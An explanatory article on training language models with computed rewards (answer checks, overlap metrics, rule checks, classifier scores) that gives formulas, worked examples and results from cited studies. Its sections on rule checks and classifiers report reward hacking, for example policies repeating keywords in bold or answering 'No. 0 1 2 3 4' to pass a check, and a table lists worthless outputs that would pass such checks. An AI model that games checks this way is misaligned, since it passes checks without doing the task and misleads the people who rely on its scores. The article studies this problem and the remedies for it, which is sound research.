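# Computed rewards for training language models without human preference labels

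## What a computed reward is and how it changes a language model

A computed reward is a number that a program assigns to a language model's output, or to the effects of that output, and that serves as the training signal in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system tries actions, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but its whole answer can be treated as a single action. The scoring program may be as simple as a comparison of a final number with a stored solution, or as elaborate as a test suite for a piece of software. In either case, no person has to compare one answer with another.

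Computed rewards are older than today's chat assistants. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) lists earlier rewards computed from BLEU and ROUGE, which score word overlap with a reference translation or summary, and from the rules of music theory. Ziegler and colleagues studied tasks where such functions capture the real goal poorly, so they asked people to choose between outputs instead. This approach became the usual way to make language models helpful. Computed rewards became central again from about 2024, when developers began to train models on long mathematical and programming problems whose results a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as the standard loop with programmatic checks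 or proofs of correctness added.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, written π(y | x), and it defines a probability distribution over outputs y given a prompt x. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to a prompt and output. The goal of training is to raise the expected reward, the average of r over the prompts in the training set and the outputs that the policy samples for them.

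*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives one common version of the loop as an algorithm. The training program draws a batch of prompts and freezes a copy of the current policy. The frozen copy generates several outputs, called rollouts, for each prompt, and the reward function scores each one. The program converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each output scored than a baseline. It then takes one or more gradient steps that make outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The updated policy generates the next batch of outputs. The policy isn't trained to imitate example answers, since it generates all the outputs used in the loop.

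Suppose the prompt is "What do 12 tickets cost at 14 euros each?" The reward function extracts the last number in the output and returns 1 if it is 168 and 0 otherwise. If four rollouts end in 168, 158, 148 and 182, their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

The rule that turns such numbers into a change of parameters is the policy gradient. For expected reward J it reads, in one line:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

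The gradient on the right points in the direction that makes the output y more likely, and the reward sets how far to go in that direction. The formula follows from writing J as a sum of π(y | x) · r(x, y) over all outputs and substituting π · ∇ log π for ∇π. Because r enters the formula only as a number, it does not have to be differentiated, so it can be computed with a regular expression, a compiler or a database query.

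The reward is one number for the whole output, while the log-probability log π(y | x) is a sum over hundreds or thousands of tokens. If a solution has nine sound steps and a mistake in the tenth, training therefore makes all ten steps less likely. Training can separate useful steps from harmful ones only by averaging over many rollouts.

### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

A reward function measures some part of what makes a text good, and a policy that maximises it without restraint may lose the rest. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent text from unconstrained training on a sentiment score. Their remedy, which later work took over widely, was to deduct from the reward an amount that depends on how far the policy π has moved from π₀, the model that it started as:

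R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

For example, an output might have a reward of 0.9 and a log ratio of 5, which means that the policy is about 148 times as likely to produce it as the starting model was. With a coefficient β of 0.1, the deduction is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which leaves 0.4. Another output with a reward of 0.6, whose probability has not changed since the start, has no deduction and so ends up with the higher reward.

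If an output has become less likely than it was under the starting model, the logarithm is negative and the deduction becomes a bonus. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the deduction equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀, so it is called the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to encourage variety and to keep the policy producing texts on which the reward function still works. In their style experiments, the reward covered only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. They found β hard to set because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model. For some experiments, they therefore adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at a target.

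### Comparing the outputs in a group

The bare policy gradient is very noisy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every sampled output gets pushed up or left alone, and the good ones gain on the bad only because they gain faster. Subtracting a baseline helps. So long as the baseline does not depend on the output, it leaves the average gradient as it was and reduces its variance. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the critic, which according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is typically as large as the policy itself. GRPO takes the baseline from the other outputs for the same prompt:

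advantage of output i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

For the four ticket answers, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero. Mroueh shows that when a fraction p of the group is correct, each correct output gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A rare correct output therefore gets a large positive advantage. If three of the four answers were correct, each correct output would get +0.58 and the wrong one would get −1.73.

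The update uses the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the frozen copy. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio above 1 + ε for outputs with a positive advantage, or below 1 − ε for outputs with a negative one, where ε is a small number. GRPO usually puts the KL penalty in the objective as a separate term, instead of subtracting it from each reward before the group comparison.

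If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and all four advantages are exactly 0. The advantages are also 0 when all four answers are correct. Such a group affects the update only through the KL penalty, and the computation spent on writing and scoring its outputs is wasted.

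This happens often. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, the probability that four independent outputs all fail is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, the probability is 96%. With sixteen outputs, these probabilities fall to about 3% and 85%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods need. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies early training as the hard phase for all-or-nothing rewards, because the policy rarely produces a fully correct answer then. One response is to add a graded score to the 0/1 check, as the developers of the Qwen2.5-Math models did.

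GRPO can amplify noise in graded scores because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 yield the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, apart from the effect of the small constant. If the difference of 0.01 is only noise in the scoring function, it still affects the update as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer would.

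### What the penalised objective aims at

It is possible to write down exactly which policy would maximise the expected reward minus the KL penalty, if the policy could take any shape at all. It is the starting model with every output reweighted by the exponential of its reward:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s and says that research on language models largely rediscovered it. For any policy q, the penalised objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of q from π*. This divergence is zero when q is π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only policy that maximises the objective.

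Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the starting model solves a task 20% of the time, and β is 0.5. The weight of each correct output is multiplied by e^(1/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.39, and the weight of each wrong output by e⁰ = 1. The total weight is 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 2.28, of which correct outputs hold 1.48, so the new success rate is 1.48 / 2.28, or about 65%. Each correct output is now 3.2 times as probable as before, and each wrong output 0.44 times as probable. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so a correct proof that was twice as common as another correct proof at the start is still twice as common.

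Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). β is hard to interpret by itself because its effect depends on the starting success rate. A β of 0.5 lifts a task from 20% to 65%, but lifts one from 1% to only 7%, and one from 90% to 98.5%. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calculates the β needed to reach a target success rate. For a target of 90%, it is about 0.23 if the starting model succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. He argues that it would be more sensible to choose the target success rate and compute β from it.

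These figures hold for the plain reward. GRPO replaces it with the normalised advantage, which acts like a larger reward. By Mroueh's formula for the ideal policy, the task with a 20% start and a β of 0.5 would reach about 97% after one complete round of optimisation, because dividing by the standard deviation of 0.4 widens the gap between a success and a failure from 1 to 2.5. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which algorithm was used.

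As β shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones in their original proportions. Without the penalty, that policy is no longer the only optimum, because a policy that always gives the same correct answer has the same expected reward. Some recent work drops the penalty anyway, on the grounds that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

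A weak penalty may not preserve variety either. A real network cannot represent every probability distribution, and memorising one valid answer is far easier for it than spreading probability over all valid answers in the right proportions. Dymetman illustrates the problem with a case small enough to compute exactly. Outputs are strings of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and an output is correct if its first and last tokens match, which holds for 9 of the 27 strings. The policy conditions only on the preceding token, so it cannot represent the rule. At β = 0.5 the trained policy still spread its probability over about 19 strings, but at β = 0.1 it put 97% on a single one. Dymetman presents the extension to large models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The prediction fits reports he cites that RLVR-trained models give better single answers but solve fewer problems when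 allowed many attempts.

### Reward models trained on preferences

The reward r can come from a hand-written program or from a reward model, which is a neural network fitted to people's choices. The policy gradient, the penalty and the group comparison work the same way in both cases.

To build a reward model, developers collect preference labels: a person sees two or more outputs for the same prompt and marks the best. As Lambert explains, the usual design takes a language model, replaces its final layer with one that returns a single score, and assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which

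P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training a reward model on preference pairs minimises −log σ(chosen score − rejected score), where σ is the logistic function. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring output is preferred, and a difference of 2 to 88%. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the fit. A reward of 2.3 from such a model therefore has no meaning on its own, whereas the average of a 0/1 answer check is the share of answers that passed.

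The labels are also noisy. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, people picked the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with the labellers they had hired 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one summarisation task. A reward model can also become less accurate as training continues, because it learned from the outputs of an earlier policy and may misjudge the new kinds of text that the policy produces. For summarisation, the team had to keep collecting labels throughout training. A program that compares a number with 168 gives the same result whichever policy wrote the number, though a policy can still find outputs that pass a check without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

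Computed rewards are not better in general, as another experiment in the same paper shows. The team trained two policies to continue passages from books in a positive tone. The first learned directly from the score of a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, and the second from a reward model built from 5,000 human comparisons. Human judges preferred the second policy's text 77% of the time. The classifier's score was exact and repeatable, but it presumably measured a slightly different quality from the one the judges had in mind.

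Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes between a learned judge and a program used as a judge. Developers often use both on one model. The report on the open model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. For open-ended tasks, a reward model compares responses with a fixed reference, and for research reports, a language model applies a rubric (a list of written criteria).

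### What "without preference labels" excludes

"Without human preference labels" means that training does not use people's judgements that one output is better than another for the same prompt, either directly or through a reward model fitted to them.

The phrase "without human preference labels" does not rule out human work. People may write the unit tests, reference answers, rules and rubrics. They may also label the examples used to train a classifier, since labeling a comment as toxic does not involve comparing it with another. What Lambert calls outcome reward models also qualify, because these networks are learned judges trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect, not on preferences. The policy itself may have gone through preference training before the computed reward was used.

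It is unclear whether rewards from a language model acting as a judge count as free of human preference labels. No person compares outputs while the judge is scoring, but the judge may have learned its standards from earlier training on such labels.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sorts rewards by the source of supervision, into learned models, rule-based functions and language-model judges. This section sorts computed rewards by what the function inspects, which makes it easier to see where a score can go wrong. Most of the kinds below rely on something that people prepared in advance. The last kind applies where exact reference answers are missing or insufficient. For that situation, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) proposes rewards that the model helps produce by verifying its own responses.

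| What the function inspects | Typical reward | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Word overlap with a reference; a rule on length or format | The reference text or the rule |
| Meaning | A classifier's score for sentiment or toxicity; a judge model's marks against a rubric | Labelled examples or written criteria |
| Answer | 1 if the final answer matches the stored one, otherwise 0 | Reference answers |
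| Execution | Unit tests passed; a proof accepted by a proof checker | Tests or formal statements |
| Application state | 1 if the database rows, files or settings are as required after an agent has acted | The required end state |
| The model's own outputs | Agreement among several samples; the model's verdict on its own answer | Prompts, and sometimes instructions for judging |

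## Scores computed from the text by metrics and rules

The computed rewards that take the least compute score only the words and characters of an output. An overlap metric compares the output with a reference text, and a rule checks whether the output meets a written condition, such as a word limit.

### Overlap with a reference text

BLEU, the overlap metric for translation, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that match the reference. Each n-gram can match only as often as it occurs there, so an output that repeats "the" six times gets two matches if the reference contains the word twice. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the formula as

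BLEU = BP · exp( Σ wₙ log pₙ ), with n running from 1 to 4

With equal weights wₙ, the exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions. The brevity penalty BP is 1 when the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the output's length and r is the reference's length. The penalty therefore lowers the score of an output half as long as its reference by 63%.

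ROUGE is a family of summarisation metrics originally based on recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers often report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

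If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the output "the cat sat" has unigram precision of 3/3 and recall of 3/6, so its F1 is 0.67. A scrambled version of the whole sentence scores a perfect 1.0, because single-word counts ignore word order.

| Output | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat the on sat cat the | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| the cat sat | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
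| the cat sat on the dog | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| a cat was sitting on the mat | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Comparing word pairs and word order detects the scrambled sentence, but in the last two rows a false statement still scores higher than a correct paraphrase on all three metrics.

These metrics are computed from counts in a finished text. A small change in a network's parameters shifts its word probabilities slightly, but the counts stay the same until the network outputs a different word. Ordinary gradient descent therefore gets no useful gradient from them. The policy gradient avoids this problem because it requires only the reward's value, not its derivative.

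### Early training on overlap metrics

Ordinary training raises the probability of each word in a reference text, given the reference words before it. When generating text, the network has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) call this mismatch exposure bias and address it by sampling from the network during training and using the BLEU or ROUGE-2 score of the sampled text as the reward.

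The plain policy gradient did not converge in a reasonable time, because a random policy choosing among some 10,000 words almost never writes anything worth rewarding. The MIXER method therefore starts from a network that has already had ordinary training. At first it applies the policy gradient only to the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps the ordinary loss for the rest. It then extends the policy gradient backwards in stages until it covers the whole sentence. MIXER raised ROUGE-2 on headline writing from 13.01 to 16.22, and BLEU on translation between German and English from 17.74 to 20.73.

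However, training a network to improve one metric could worsen another. On headlines, the network rewarded with ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for ordinary training without reinforcement learning and 9.32 for the network rewarded with BLEU. This happened even though both metrics count word sequences shared with the same references.

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) simplified the method by changing the baseline. For each image, the network writes one caption by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word. The sampled caption's advantage is its reward minus the other caption's reward. If the sampled caption scores 110 and the other scores 95, the update makes the sampled caption more likely, with a weight of 15. Like the group average in GRPO, this baseline requires no critic.

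The reward was CIDEr, a captioning metric that compares an output with several human captions and gives rare n-grams more weight. The best CIDEr score on the public MSCOCO captioning test server rose from 104.9 to 114.7. BLEU and ROUGE-L also rose in the team's own tests, so training on one overlap metric does not always lower scores on the others.

None of these figures involved a human reader. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained networks to summarise news articles, using the self-critical baseline with ROUGE-L as the reward. They also had five people rate each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10.

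| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood loss | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both losses mixed | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The network with the best ROUGE score wrote by far the least readable summaries. One of them, on a Formula 1 race, got a ROUGE-1 of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the summary from ordinary training. It contains "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Such fragments presumably include matching words without the extra words that complete sentences need. ROUGE-2 was an even worse reward, because the summaries ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

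The remedy was a weighted sum of the two losses:

L = γ · L(reward) + (1 − γ) · L(likelihood), with γ = 0.9984

The weight looks extreme because the two losses differ greatly in size. The likelihood term works much like the KL penalty, but it pulls the network towards the reference summaries rather than its starting point. It reduced the gain in ROUGE-1 by about 45% but raised readability slightly above that of ordinary training. A later paper, *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), suggests that using ROUGE as both the reward and the test amplifies its known flaws.

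### BLEU with stronger models

Overlap rewards had a poor reputation by the time Chang and colleagues returned to them with modern language models. They first tested how often BLEU gives the higher score to whichever of two chatbot answers a human user preferred. With five reference answers written by other language models, BLEU agreed with the user 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for a rule that always picks the longer answer. Agreement depended heavily on the references. With a single reference from a very small model, it fell to 60.9%, below the length rule. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different.

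The team then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with no prior instruction training, on 5,000 prompts where its first attempts had low BLEU scores. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6. Training on the reward model gave 45.9, imitating the reference answers gave 40.0, and random rewards gave 35.3. On Llama-3.1-8B, imitation did slightly better than both rewards, so the advantage over imitation does not hold for every model.

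A language model graded these benchmarks, but two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

This is much better than the 2017 result. Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better algorithms. Their reward uses no preference labels directly, but the references reflect a lot of human judgement. The training prompts came from a pool in which people wrote 45% of the references. Much of the rest came from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which had themselves been through preference training.

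### Rules that a program can check

A rule check needs no reference text. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, and 541 prompts that each contain one or more of them. Zhou, Lu and colleagues designed this benchmark, IFEval, to test models, but the same programs can be used to compute rewards. The table shows five of the instruction types with invented outputs that would pass.

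| Instruction | What the program does | A worthless output that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in at least 400 words | Counts the words | One word, 400 times |
| Include the keywords "budget" and "delay" | Searches for both words | "budget delay" |
| Give the entire output as JSON, a standard data format | Runs a JSON parser | An empty object, {} |
| Write only in Finnish | Runs a language identifier | A Finnish text on another subject |
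| Use no commas | Searches for a comma | "Yes" |

A language check can also give a graded score, such as the share of words in the requested language. This is useful when a policy switches languages within an answer.

Even simple checks are sometimes wrong. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a plain text comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose version of each check. It removes asterisks, the first line or the last line, in every combination, and accepts the output if any of the eight resulting versions passes. GPT-4 passed on 76.9% of prompts with the strict checks and 79.3% with the loose ones. The loose check can also wrongly accept an output that breaks a word limit, because removing the first line may bring it under the limit.

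When a prompt contains several rules, the reward can be the sum of the points for each rule or a single point for meeting them all. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open models, uses the second method, which makes success much rarer. For example, a policy that meets each of five independent rules 70% of the time meets all five only 17% of the time.

Reinforcement learning still has compliant answers to reward, because models often produce one if they get enough attempts. *VerIF* (2025) reports that in pilot tests on two models, pass@64 on IFEval (the probability that at least one of 64 outputs is correct) was over 20% higher than the success rate of a single output.

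### Training on rule checks

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, asked whether such training teaches a model to follow instructions in general or only the rules it has practised. They wrote 58 new rules for a benchmark, IFBench, and 29 different ones for training. Each training prompt combined an ordinary request with one or more rules from those 29 and IFEval's 25, and they used a list of conflicts to avoid combining contradictory rules. They then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 that had already gone through preference training.

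The model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, whose rule types were used in training, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, whose rules were not. The skill transferred unevenly to the new rules. Compliance rose from 7.0% to 48.1% for rules about individual words, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% for rules about counting. Variety in training helped. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the test range. Training on a range wider than the test's was at least as good as training on the test range in most cases.

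The team also used the same checkers to build pairs of passing and failing answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. From the same starting model, GRPO reached 89.7 on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7. The gap was smaller on IFBench, where GRPO scored 30.6 and DPO scored 29.3.

Answers got worse in other respects. The main model's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, but scores on knowledge and mathematics tests changed by about two points or less. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and also required certain keywords, at least 972 words and six highlighted passages. An over-trained model just repeated the keywords in bold over and over.

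As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. An output that satisfied at least some of its rules gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped to 30, so most of the gain on unseen rules disappeared. Using a reward model also brings preference labels back into the reward.

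### Quality that the rules leave out

The loss of quality occurs in more than one model. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five settings. On average, training on rule checks raised compliance on IFBench from 27.0% to 44.9% and cut answer quality from 4.5 to 3.0 on a ten-point scale. Quality fell by 1.3 points even on prompts where the model had met the rules before training.

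DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model, shows the same weakness. It gave a good explanation when it received a request alone, but when the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Language models assigned all these quality scores, so the exact size of the difference is less certain than its direction, which is clear from examples like this one.

A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem. On the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality left compliance at 23.0%, against 22.2% before training. Yoon and colleagues trace the failure to a missing term. For a request x, rules c and an answer y, Bayes' rule gives

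log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term doesn't depend on the answer. The reward uses rule checks in place of the first term on the right, which concerns whether the answer obeys the rules. It leaves out the second term, which concerns how plausible the answer is as a reply to the request alone.

The frozen starting model can estimate that plausibility as an average log-probability per token. Rewarding it directly failed because repetitive text is highly predictable. The smallest model's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9. The team's method, CALIF, therefore rewards plausibility within a range. The starting model answers each prompt once with the rules and once without them, and the plausibility of these two answers sets the lower and upper limits. An output within the limits earns a bonus of 0.1 if it meets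 at least one rule. An output below the lower limit keeps only its points for the rules, and one above the upper limit gets nothing.

With CALIF, average quality stayed at 4.6 and compliance rose to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as that from rule checks alone. The reward uses no preference labels, but it assumes that the starting model already answers requests well.

Across three benchmarks with broader written criteria, models trained on the rule checks alone beat their starting models in 14 of 45 comparisons, while CALIF models did so in 40. On one benchmark, training Tülu 3 on the checks alone raised its format score from 51.4 to 55.4 but lowered its score for semantic requirements from 60.8 to 56.4.

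A rule can consistently check whether a text has 400 words or parses as JSON, but not whether it answers the question. Rules can't check many other requests at all, such as "write with a funny tone", which Zhou and colleagues give as an example of an unclear standard. *LIFT* (2026) keeps the format rules but bases most of the reward on content requirements, so a well-formatted document with nothing in it earns almost no points. *LIFT* presents the expected reduction in reward hacking as a hypothesis.

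## Classifier scores as rewards

A classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into classes, such as cheerful or insulting, and returns an estimated probability for each class. Developers can use that probability as a reward to train a policy on qualities that are hard to write down as rules.

### From labelled text to a number

Developers first collect labelled texts, such as product reviews marked positive or negative, and train the classifier to predict the labels. They then freeze its parameters while the policy trains. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes an output, the classifier scores it, and the score for the desired class serves as the reward for updating the policy. The update uses only this number, so the classifier and the policy can have different designs and even different vocabularies.

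A two-class classifier computes a raw number z and converts it to a probability p = σ(z), where σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Solving for z gives the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The reward can be p, log p or the log-odds, and these behave quite differently when p is near 0 or 1.

| Probability p | Log-odds | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −4.61 |
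| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −0.010 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | −0.001 |

When a classifier's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, a reward equal to the probability increases by 0.009, while a reward equal to the log-odds increases by 2.3. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the first gain offsets the penalty for an increase of only 0.09 in the log ratio between the policy and its starting model, and the second offsets an increase of 23. Rewarding probabilities therefore does little to change the policy further once the probability is close to 1, whereas rewarding log-odds keeps pushing it toward more extreme text.

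GRPO's group comparison removes the scale of the rewards but not this difference in shape. Suppose three outputs have probabilities of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.999. If the reward is the probability, their advantages are −1.41, +0.69 and +0.73, so the two good outputs count almost equally. With log-odds, the advantages are −1.34, +0.27 and +1.07. The wider gap between the two good outputs helps if the classifier's extra confidence reflects better text, but if it reflects a greater number of telltale words, the policy learns to use more of them.

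The log-probability changes little when p is near 1 and sharply when p is near 0, so it mainly penalizes outputs that clearly fail. With β = 1, the ideal policy from the first section gives each output a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times p. If the classifier's probabilities are right, then by Bayes' rule this policy is the starting model's distribution conditioned on the output belonging to the desired class.

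### A review classifier applied to fiction

Classifier scores may be accurate only for text that resembles the classifier's training data. The sentiment experiment by Ziegler and colleagues did not clearly meet this condition even at the start of training, because it applied a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to fiction. The policy received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and added 24 more. The reward was the log-odds that the whole passage was a positive review.

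The team used the classifier in place of a human judge to test preference learning on a task where they knew the true reward. A simulated labeller always chose the continuation with the higher classifier score, and the team trained a reward model on these choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, training the language model with the reward model raised the classifier score nearly as much as training it with the classifier directly.

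Because the team knew the reward, they could also estimate the best possible score at each distance from the starting model by reweighting that model's samples. After training on 2 million continuations, the policy still scored well below this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. Policies that moved further from the starting model scored higher but wrote less natural text.

Without a KL penalty, the text became incoherent. Two continuations of the same romantic passage both began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The reviews used to train the classifier presumably contained nothing like this, so its score was an extrapolation. Like a reward model, a frozen classifier becomes less reliable as the policy produces text less like the classifier's training data.

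The KL penalty limits this drift but cannot correct a mismatch that exists from the start. The instructions to the labellers may explain why people preferred the policy trained on human choices. Labellers were told to look for "positive and happy" continuations and to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, but a review can be positive about a product without anyone in it being happy.

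### Rewards computed from conversations

In a dialogue, the user's next message can also serve as evidence. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, combined signals from both sides of a conversation into one reward. They measured sentiment with DeepMoji, a network trained to predict the emojis in tweets. It outputs probabilities for 64 emojis, and a weighted sum of these gives a single score that is higher for cheerful text. They computed the other signals with simple programs and a sentence-embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors that can be compared.

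| Reward | How the program computes it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | Emoji-based score of the user's reply | 0.10 |
| User laughter | Count of strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the reply | 0.10 |
| Bot sentiment | Emoji-based score of the bot's message | 0.10 |
| Bot question | 0.5 for a question word, 0.5 for a question mark | 0.10 |
| Word similarity | Words that the user's and the bot's messages share | 0.15 |
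| Sentence similarity | Closeness of the two messages' embeddings | 0.15 |
| Conversation repetition | Higher when the bot repeats itself less across messages | 0.15 |
| Utterance repetition | Higher when the bot repeats itself less within a message | 0.15 |

Jaques and colleagues started with 30 candidate signals and kept those that were higher for responses users had upvoted than for responses they had downvoted. Two plausible candidates, the length of the conversation and the specificity of the response, failed this test. User votes therefore helped determine the reward, although they are not part of its calculation.

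The team trained offline, on 45,179 logged pairs of user messages and bot responses, so that a partly trained bot would not learn bad behavior from live users. Unfamiliar text is especially risky in offline training because the algorithm estimates the value of responses that never appear in the log, and nothing corrects an estimate that is too high. One bot trained without a KL penalty, which discourages divergence from the original language model, asked questions constantly and used the maximum number of tokens in every sentence. Bots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users than the original model did.

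People still rated the trained bots lower than the original model. Eighty crowd workers chatted with the bots and scored them on five seven-point scales, including fluency, diversity and empathy. The original model's ratings summed to 16.0, compared with 12.2 for the best bot trained on the combined reward and 8.7 for the bot trained without the penalty. Diversity fell the most, and the transcripts contained more repetition even though two of the eight rewards discouraged it. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, because the log was small, the bots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. The result was the same with a stronger original model, which scored 18.6 against 14.7 for the best trained bot.

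They also trained bots on one signal at a time and concluded that implicit signals work better than manual votes, which users cast too rarely. The ratings only weakly support this. The bot trained on votes had a total rating of 14.5, and only two of the seven bots trained on single computed signals did better. The higher of the two, trained to avoid repetition, had a total of 15.5, and each total has a margin of error of about 2 points.

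### Entailment as a reward for factual summaries

A summary should contain only what its source supports. This goal is narrower than good conversation, and it matches an existing classification task called textual entailment. An entailment classifier estimates whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. Here the premise is the article and the hypothesis is the summary. The survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes a 2018 summarisation model by Li and colleagues that used an entailment score in its training.

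Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a model with 11 billion parameters in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. Their classifier is the same size and outputs "1" if the article supports the summary and "0" if it does not. When the policy finishes a summary, it receives the log-probability of "1" as its reward. A KL term keeps the policy close to a model trained on example summaries.

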